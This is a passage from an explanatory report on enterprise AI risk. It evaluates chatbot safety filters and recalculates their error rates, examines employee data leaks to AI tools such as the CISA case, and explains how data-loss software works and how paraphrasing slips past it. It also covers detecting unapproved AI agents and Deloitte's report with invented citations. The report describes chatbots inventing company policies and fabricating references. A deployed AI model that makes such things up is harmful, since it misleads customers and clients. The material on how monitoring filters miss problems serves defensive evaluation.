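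That conclusion is too strong for a company that runs a customer chatbot. The collection also includes general-purpose chatbots and goes back to Microsoft's 2016 chatbot Tay, which denied the Holocaust. A flaw in the model also may not be the only cause of a failure. Cursor's model invented a policy, but the company had let it send emails under a human name, apparently without checking what it wrote. Calling such a failure a "model flaw" obscures the company's decisions, which are much easier to change than the model.

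The consequences were mostly limited. The deployer made no operational change in 69% of the incidents, repaired the system in 19% and shut it down in 12%. The main harm was damage to reputation in 87% of the incidents and financial loss in only two. How the incidents were selected partly explains this. Transcripts become public when somebody finds them funny or shocking, so the collection leaves out companies that quietly refund misled customers.

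The study tested ten specialised filters and, for comparison, three general models given a written policy. Its column labelled as the false positive rate gives the share of flags that were wrong, which is one minus the precision. The table below recalculates the false positive rate by dividing the number of safe conversations each filter flagged by 68, the total number of safe conversations. Le Jeune and colleagues say they ran each filter on both sets but do not report how many safe conversations passed, so the recalculation assumes that every filter scored all 68.

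| Filter | Unsafe flagged, of 68 | True positive rate | Safe flagged, of 68 | False positive rate, recalculated | Rate as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with policy | 61 | 89.7% | 5 | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with policy | 60 | 88.2% | 3 | 4.4% | 4.8% |
| LLM Guard | 52 | 76.5% | 35 | 51.5% | 40.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with policy | 51 | 75.0% | 2 | 2.9% | 3.8% |
| LangChain Eval | 47 | 69.1% | 8 | 11.8% | 14.6% |
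| Lakera | 38 | 55.9% | 33 | 48.5% | 46.5% |
| Granite Guardian | 34 | 50.0% | 17 | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 48.5% | 1 | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | 29 | 42.6% | 12 | 17.6% | 29.3% |
| Mistral Moderation | 29 | 42.6% | 19 | 27.9% | 39.6% |
| ShieldGemma | 24 | 35.3% | 12 | 17.6% | 33.3% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 11.8% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Perspective | 7 | 10.3% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

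The correction raises LLM Guard's false alarm rate from two in five safe conversations to more than half. Lakera flagged 56% of the unsafe conversations and 49% of the safe ones, which is little better than flagging half of all conversations at random. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma had far fewer false alarms than the printed column shows.

OpenAI Moderation and Perspective raised no false alarms but missed about nine in ten unsafe conversations. Both are built to detect abusive and similar content, and most chatbots that give wrong answers do so politely, so the misses don't mean the classifiers were faulty.

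Le Jeune and colleagues give three reasons for the weak results. Most filters check one message at a time and miss problems that develop over several. They cannot detect false statements without a reliable source of facts. And a generic filter doesn't include a particular company's rules, such as which promises its chatbot may make.

The general models did best, but they had advantages. Their policy was the study's own list of ten hazards, drawn from the same collection of incidents, while the specialised filters checked for whatever their vendors had chosen. The general models could also read the whole conversation. GPT-4o had drafted the safe replies, which may have made it more likely to accept them. LangChain Eval, which also used a general model but did not handle whole conversations, caught 69%. This fits the view that context helps, although LangChain Eval's instructions also differed.

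The scoring favoured some of the other filters, those that could read only one message at a time. The researchers counted an unsafe conversation as detected if any message set off such a filter, including one from the customer, but in the safe conversations they gave it only the chatbot's replies. A filter that reacted to a rude customer could therefore get credit for detecting a bad answer it had missed, without a matching false alarm in the safe version.

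A high score on this collection is also weak evidence that a model can recognise invented company policies. More than a third of the incidents involved misinformation, and GPT-4o missed only seven conversations in all, so it probably recognised many of the false statements. But several concerned public facts, as when Meta's chatbot BlenderBot called a Dutch politician a terrorist. A model can know such facts from its training, while an airline's current refund rule is much harder to judge from memory.

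The scores are out of date because providers have replaced all three general models several times since April 2025, but the reasons for the failures should stay relevant longer. A newer model may reason better about the text it receives, but a filter that never receives the refund policy still cannot check an answer against that policy.

### Why most flags can be wrong

In the study, half of the conversations were unsafe. In a real chatbot's traffic, the share should be far smaller, and this changes how many of a filter's flags are right. With s as the share of harmful conversations, the precision is:

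precision = s × TPR / [s × TPR + (1 − s) × FPR]

TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The table applies GPT-4o's rates, 61/68 and 5/68, to a million conversations.

| Share of harmful conversations | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the study | 449,000 | 36,800 | 92.4% |
| 10% | 89,700 | 66,200 | 57.5% |
| 1% | 8,970 | 72,800 | 11.0% |
| 0.1% | 897 | 73,500 | 1.2% |

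If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, the reviewer still finds about 90% of the harmful ones, but 82 of its 83 flags are wrong. That rate is an assumption, and each company has to estimate its own, for instance by having staff read a random sample. At one in 1,000, a sample of 3,000 conversations would contain about three harmful ones.

A filter with fewer false alarms may not solve the problem. Azure AI Content Safety would flag about 14,700 harmless conversations in the same million, a fifth as many as GPT-4o, but it would find only 485 of the 1,000 harmful ones. Only 3.2% of the conversations it flagged would actually be harmful.

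These numbers are uncertain because they come from only 68 conversations. If the measured false positive rate is 5 in 68, the true rate could be from about 3% to 16%, which puts the precision between roughly 0.6% and 2.7%. OpenAI Moderation had no false positives, but its true rate could still be as high as about 4%, or some 43,000 false alarms per million. Le Jeune and colleagues warn against using their collection as a quantitative benchmark.

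Ordinary traffic may also be easier to classify than the study's safe conversations, which came from incidents and often still contained the customer's provocation. A filter would probably raise fewer false alarms on questions about opening hours. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer that finds 90% of the harmful ones needs a false positive rate of about 0.09% for half the conversations it flags to be harmful. Demonstrating such a low rate takes at least 3,300 harmless conversations without a false alarm, about 50 times as many as the study had.

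A company with a busy chatbot can collect that many in a few days. It can run the filter on past conversations and test it the way it would test a configuration scanner. This means checking a sample of the flags and planting invented cases, such as answers that contradict the company's refund policy.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the software does next. If it blocks every flagged answer, then at GPT-4o's error rate, about one in 14 customers with an ordinary request would get no answer. If employees spend one minute checking each flag, they would work about 1,240 hours per million conversations. The software could instead have the chatbot write a new answer that quotes the policy page, or offer to connect the customer with a person. A false alarm would then cause only a short delay, so the company could tolerate many more of them.

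Combining two checks, as with agent traces, can also raise the precision. Suppose a keyword rule selects answers that mention a price, a refund or a deadline, and 2% of a million conversations match. If all 1,000 harmful conversations are among these 20,000, the harmful share rises from 0.1% to 5%. The same reviewer then produces 897 correct flags and about 1,400 false alarms, a precision of 39%. If the rule catches only half of the harmful conversations, the precision drops to 24% and nobody reviews the other half. Sam's email about using one device per subscription might well have been missed this way, because a false login rule can be stated without mentioning a price, a refund or a deadline.

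## Staff who share secrets with AI tools or trust false output

A filter on a company's customer chatbot has no access to employees' conversations with other AI tools. An employee may paste a contract into a public chatbot or copy an invented fact from an approved assistant into a report. Data loss prevention (DLP) software can detect some of the leaks but not the invented facts.

### What happens to the text an employee sends

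When an employee submits a prompt, the text goes to the provider's servers, and what happens to it next depends mostly on the account's terms. The table shows typical terms, though they differ between providers and sometimes change.

| | Free or personal account | Business account |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Until the employee deletes the chat, and often for a while afterwards | For a period that the contract or the company's administrator sets |
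| Human review | The provider's staff may read some conversations | Usually only for support or suspected misuse |
| Training | Often allowed unless the user opts out | Usually excluded by default |
| Sharing links | The employee decides | The administrator can often restrict them |
| Company's access to the record | None | Often available through an administrator's log |

Free and paid accounts for AI tools look much the same on screen. Paterson (2026), in *Employees Are Misusing AI tools at Work*, argues that workers don't distinguish between free and paid tools. He runs a security company, Harmonic Security, so he has a commercial interest in the problem.

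A model seldom repeats a passage it saw only once in training, though training is the risk that attracts the most attention. A sharing link can expose a secret more directly, because anyone with the address can read the conversation. The company can have a link removed, which it can't do with a passage in a trained model.

### Samsung in 2023 and CISA in 2025

The best-known early case is Samsung's. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), the company banned generative AI tools for its staff in 2023 after discovering that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot.

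A more recent case involved Madhu Gottumukkala, the acting head of CISA, the US agency that defends civilian government networks. In January 2026 the news site Politico reported that he had uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. The documents were unclassified but marked "for official use only". TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026) relays the account of four officials at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department. DHS blocked ChatGPT for most employees, but soon after arriving in May 2025, Gottumukkala had asked for special permission to use it.

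The uploads set off several automatic warnings, but the monitoring apparently did not stop them. Senior officials began a review of the possible damage, and its conclusions were still unclear when the story broke. Software can easily recognise a fixed phrase such as "for official use only", so a stricter rule could have blocked any document in which the phrase was readable as text.

CISA confirmed the permission but disputed the dates. Hansen's *CISA Confirms Acting Director Used ChatGPT Under Short-Term Exception* quotes the agency as saying the use was "short-term and limited" and "with DHS controls in place". The agency said Gottumukkala last used ChatGPT in mid-July, but Politico's sources said several alerts came in the first week of August. Both can be true only if the alerts came weeks after the uploads. The department's logs should show when each upload happened, but it has not published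 them with the statement.

In a letter of 5 February, Senator Grassley (2026) asked for a list of the documents and the findings of the review. He also asked whether anyone had contacted OpenAI to have the files removed. That is the practical question after any such alert, because an internal inquiry alone leaves the documents where they are. Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026) reports that the department moved Gottumukkala to another post later that month. There had been several other disputes during his time at the agency, so the uploads may have had little to do with the move.

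### How often staff disclose confidential data

Records of what employees did are better evidence than survey answers, because people forget and some hide what they do. Palmer (2026), in *Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year*, reports a 93% increase in employees attempting to upload sensitive data. This figure describes behaviour, but it is a growth rate and doesn't give the share of employees or prompts involved. If the number of people using AI at work had doubled over the same year, the average user would have made slightly fewer attempts. Software may also have blocked some attempts, and the count depends on how the monitoring software defines sensitive data.

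Surveys can cover employees whose companies keep no records of AI use. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 study of 48,000 people worldwide, in which 58% of employees regularly used AI tools at work. Free public tools were more common (70%) than tools from the employer (42%), so at least 12% must have used both. In the same study, 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke company policy, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it. However, an employee may break policy without disclosing a secret, for example by having a public chatbot polish a harmless email.

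In *47% of security leaders have experienced sensitive data exposure through AI tools*, McCague (2026) presents a survey for BlackFog, which sells software to control AI use. The security leaders reported what they had noticed. A large company is more likely than a small one to have had at least one exposure, so the 47% can't be converted into a rate per employee.

In IBM's 2025 study of data breaches, one in five of the breached organisations had suffered a breach due to shadow AI. The share among all organisations must be lower. Canale and Soulis explain that the figure covers only breached organisations, but elsewhere they write that one organisation in five suffered such a breach. On average, a breach cost $670,000 more at organisations with a lot of shadow AI. These organisations may have had weaker security in other ways too, so shadow AI may not account for the whole difference.

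A company can estimate its own rate by having a trusted employee check a random sample of its prompts, both flagged and unflagged.

### How data loss prevention works on prompts

Data loss prevention (DLP) software intercepts or copies the text, extracts what it can from attached files, checks the result against the company's rules, and acts accordingly. The data it can detect depends first on which locations it monitors.

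| Place | What the software can read | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | The text before it leaves, the website and often the account in use | Other browsers, desktop programs, private devices |
| Network | Connections to AI services, and their content if the company decrypts the traffic | Laptops outside the company network, models that run on the laptop itself |
| Device | Files, copied text and running programs | Private devices, tools that run entirely in the cloud |
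| The AI service's own log | Conversations in the company's accounts | Personal accounts and every other AI service |

None of these will notice an employee who photographs the screen with a private phone and uploads the picture from there.

DLP software can recognise confidential text, such as card numbers or business plans, using pattern rules and trained classifiers, as content filters do. It can also use fingerprints to identify passages from documents the company has registered in advance.

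Suppose an employee asks a chatbot to draft a reply to a customer whose complaint contains the number 4111 1111 1111 1111, which payment companies use for tests. The pattern rule finds the 16 digits and checks them with a formula built into card numbers. It doubles the first digit and every second one after it, subtracts nine from any result above nine, and adds everything up. The doubled digits give 8 + 14 = 22 and the others give 8, for a total of 30. Valid card numbers give a multiple of ten, so the rule flags the prompt. About nine in ten random 16-digit numbers fail this check, so it avoids many false alarms over order numbers.

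The same employee then asks for help with a secret merger plan that contains the sentence "Halden will buy Morrow Foods for 310 million euros on 9 March." A general pattern rule would not recognise any part of this sentence. Fingerprinting software can store a short code for each of its eight overlapping runs of five words. If the employee pastes the sentence unchanged, all eight codes match. If the employee replaces "buy" with "acquire", five still match, which may be enough to trigger an alarm.

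The employee may instead write, "We're taking over the frozen-food firm across the river just before spring. Draft a calm message to its staff." This prompt shares no run of five words with the original text, so fingerprinting misses it, as pattern matching does. A classifier may detect that the text concerns a takeover, but the words alone don't show whether the takeover is secret, since the same prompt would be harmless after the announcement.

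| Prompt | Pattern | Fingerprint | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint with a card number | Flags it | Misses it unless the complaint is registered | Probably flags it |
| Sentence copied from the merger plan | Misses it | Flags it | May flag it |
| Merger plan in the employee's own words | Misses it | Misses it | May flag it |
| Question about a takeover in the newspaper | Correctly ignores it | Correctly ignores it | May flag it wrongly |

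A more sensitive classifier would catch more paraphrased secrets, but because few prompts contain secrets, false alarms would soon outnumber correct ones. A company can test its own software by asking staff to paraphrase an invented plan 50 times and counting how many versions it flags.

When the software finds a match, it can record the event, warn the employee, redact the text or block the prompt. Recording doesn't interrupt anyone, but it doesn't stop the disclosure. A warning gives the employee a chance to reconsider, and helps most with honest mistakes. Redaction replaces the card number with a placeholder before the prompt is sent, and the chatbot can still draft the reply. It does little to protect the merger plan, because the secret lies in the meaning of the whole request. Blocking stops the disclosure, but a false alarm also stops legitimate work and may lead the employee to use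 a private phone instead. Companies can reasonably block what the software identifies almost with certainty, such as card numbers and marked documents, and use warnings when a classifier's result is less certain. They also need to test the rules once they are in place, as Copilot's failure to follow confidentiality labels showed.

### Personal accounts, shadow AI and staff privacy

Blocking an AI service by its web address works only if the company doesn't use that service itself. If it has bought business accounts, employees may be able to sign in to personal accounts at the same address. Software in the browser can sometimes detect which account is in use, and some providers let a company allow only its own accounts on its network. Without these controls, the company can't tell from the connection whether an employee is using a business or personal account.

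Network software finds unapproved services by comparing traffic with a catalogue of known applications. Canale and Soulis note that Microsoft's product covers more than 31,000 applications but can't discover any outside its catalogue. Approved software can also gain AI features in an update. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a study of critical infrastructure, lists these embedded features and personal accounts among the things that make it harder for an organisation to see how its staff use AI.

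Agents that run on an employee's laptop are harder to find than chatbots. Network monitoring may detect a connection to a model provider but not which program opened it, and an agent can be a home-made script of a few dozen lines that no software inventory lists. Looking for suspicious behaviour doesn't solve this, because a program that connects to a remote service and runs commands may be an agent or an ordinary tool that installs software.

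Canale and Soulis built Agent Detector, a free Windows program that identifies AI agents by combining their behaviour with the identity of the service they connect to. They tested it on 12 artificial agents, three other AI components and nine harmless programs, five times each. Some of the harmless programs behaved exactly like agents but connected to services unrelated to AI. Two simple rules based on behaviour alone wrongly flagged all of these programs, while Agent Detector flagged none of them and found every agent in most of the runs.

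The detector's developers also designed the test, which ran on a single computer, so the result shows that the idea can work but not how many agents it would find in a company. An agent that connected only from time to time appeared in about one scan in three. If hourly scans were independent, they would have about a 96% chance of finding such an agent within eight hours (1 − (2/3)^8). They could still all miss a script that runs once for a minute.

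Monitoring can also expose employees' private lives. A person may ask a chatbot about an illness, a debt or a dispute with a manager, and software that stores every prompt gives the company a sensitive record it didn't have before. Canale and Soulis cite researchers who inferred the topic of 53% of an AI assistant's responses from encrypted traffic alone. In the European Union, such monitoring falls under data protection law, and in some countries employee representatives have a say in it.

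Agent Detector never reads prompts or file contents, and if it finds a password for an AI service, it records only that one exists. It shows the employee a notice to acknowledge and blocks nothing. Microsoft's comparable scans run without notice to the employee. Because Agent Detector doesn't read prompts, it can't detect whether one contained confidential material such as a merger plan. A company that uses a DLP system to read prompts can limit the intrusion by checking the text on the employee's own device and keeping only the type of match, unless an investigation needs more.

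### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a 237-page report by the consulting firm Deloitte, which had cost A$440,000. It examined the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited a colleague, the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford, with a book he had never heard of. He knew at once that either an AI had invented the book or it was "the world's best kept secret", according to Paoli (2025) in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (the headline gives the cost in US dollars).

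Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, report that Deloitte's corrected version that October omitted a dozen references to two works Crawford had never written and two references to a non-existent report by a Swedish professor. Deloitte also removed a quotation attributed to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court judgment. Those paragraphs did not exist, and the original report had misspelt the judge's name.

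The new version disclosed that Deloitte had used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The department had licensed the tool and hosted it in its own cloud account, so the tool was approved, the data stayed where it belonged, and nobody disclosed a secret. DLP could not have helped because it compares text with a description of what is confidential, and an invented book title is not confidential. The failure happened when someone put the title into the report without looking for the book.

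Rudge concluded that the recommendations could no longer be trusted because an AI had done the core analysis. Deloitte wrote that the corrections did not affect its findings, and the department kept the recommendations. Deloitte's disclosure was narrower than Rudge's claim, referring to "traceability and documentation gaps", and doesn't establish that the AI did the core analysis. False references don't prove that a conclusion is wrong, but they prevent readers from checking it. Deloitte's assurance therefore rests on the same review process that missed the false references.

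The client's own checks didn't find the errors. An email released by DEWR contains a journalist's enquiry listing the doubtful references, and the Department of Finance wrote to Deloitte after reading about them in the press. According to the Australian Greens (2025), Finance officials told a Senate hearing that the refund was A$97,587, or 22% of the price. Days later, Deloitte (2025) accepted in a letter of apology that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". An anonymous source told Tadros and Karp that an internal inquiry had blamed human error and reached no conclusion about AI.

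Lawyers have made the same mistake in court. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reports that courts in several jurisdictions have punished lawyers who submitted AI-written documents with invented citations. The courts treated these as failures of professional checking, not excusable errors of the tool. A lawyer's invented case is more likely to be discovered than a consultant's invented book, because an opponent has a strong incentive to look it up.

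### Checks that can find a false statement

In a source check, a program can search library catalogues and court databases for the title, author, year and paragraph number of each reference in the finished work. Crawford's supposed books would have had no entry, and a search of the judgment would have shown that it had no paragraph 25. The program can't establish whether a real source supports the sentence that cites it, so someone has to open the source and read the passage.

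Reading every source takes time, so a reviewer may check a random sample. Suppose a hypothetical report has 140 references and 14 are false, as many as Tadros and Karp list for the two professors. A random sample of 20 would include at least one false reference about 90% of the time, and one is enough to justify checking the rest. If only one reference were false, a sample of 20 would include it just 14% of the time. Checking all 140 at five minutes each takes less than 12 hours, a small expense on a contract worth A$440,000. Sampling is more reasonable for short internal notes.

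Someone also has to be responsible for the check. Deloitte's apology implies that it had review procedures and that staff did not follow them. A list of who opened each reference and which page has the supporting passage would reveal skipped checks as gaps, which a signature on the last page wouldn't do. The list would also show the client where to look.

### Whether warnings make people check

Many AI tools warn users to check important information. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested this warning in a randomised trial with 186 medical students. Each student read three ambiguous cases and chose between two diagnoses for each. They then saw advice, presented as ChatGPT's, that argued for the other diagnosis, and could change their answer. Half of the students also saw the warning. They changed 15.9% of their diagnoses, while the other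 half changed 15.3%.

The trial doesn't prove that warnings are useless. The odds of a student changing an answer after a warning could be anywhere from about half to two and a half times the odds without one. The students also gave the advice only half as much weight as people typically did in earlier experiments of this kind, so there was little trust for the warning to reduce. Both diagnoses were plausible, so a student who took the advice wasn't necessarily accepting a falsehood.

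Stronger instructions have also had mixed results. *Interacting with fallible AI* describes four experiments in which researchers told some participants to stay sceptical and check every piece of AI advice. The instructions helped in only one experiment, and overall the participants who received them tended to perform slightly worse. Training may not be enough either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of instruction about AI. Those who could consult a version of ChatGPT with deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those who received correct suggestions. About 30% of the participants never consulted it, so the effect on those who did was probably larger than the average effect.

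Another approach makes people commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which reviews this research, reports that for single decisions this reduces blind acceptance more reliably than explanations do. But three versions of the method failed in a study of 373 people who judged the risk of psychiatric patients becoming violent. Kıyak and colleagues' students had all given their own diagnosis first, so the trial tested the warning on people who already had this protection. A company can use the method when an employee assesses a loan application. It suits a 237-page report less well, because nobody can write the report first just to compare it with the AI's.

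Blanchard and colleagues find that general warnings are among the weakest measures in the studies they review. Showing sources works better because it makes answers easier to check. An explanation without sources can increase trust in both right and wrong answers. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail also look promising. But the false statements in the Deloitte case came with references that looked like sources, so software that displays citations should confirm that each one exists before an employee sees it.

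### Bans compared with approved tools

Some employees secretly keep using AI tools after their company bans them. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a survey in which 66% of office workers admitted to using banned AI tools. *New study claims most of us are now using unauthorized AI tools* (Hale, 2026), published three days earlier on the same website, gives a figure of two-thirds for "unapproved" tools. The articles may describe the same survey, so they shouldn't count as two confirmations. The difference in wording also matters, because a company may not have banned a tool it hasn't approved.

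Such surveys show that some employees use AI tools despite bans, but not how much use the bans prevent. To measure that, researchers would have to compare the same employees before and after a ban, or similar companies with and without one. *Governing Bring Your Own AI* (2026) instead uses a model to estimate the risk. In the model, prohibition leaves the risk close to its level without any special measures, while a combination of technical controls, rules and training reduces it substantially. The result depends on the values the researchers chose for each measure, so it supports the argument for approved tools but does not confirm it.

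An approved tool helps because most staff want AI for ordinary tasks such as drafting and summarising, and a business account lets them do these under better terms and with a record that the company can inspect. Some staff still want a different tool. Gottumukkala asked for ChatGPT even though DHS had its own chatbot, DHSChat, which kept text inside government networks. An exception like his needs its own limits, such as allowing typed questions but not file uploads.

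For most companies, an approved tool with warnings and a few firm blocks seems better than a general ban. A ban on outside tools can still make sense for teams that handle merger plans or classified work, if the company enforces it on its devices and accepts that employees can get around it on their private phones. Neither policy reduces reliance on false output, and an approved tool may increase it if employees assume the company's approval means its answers are correct.
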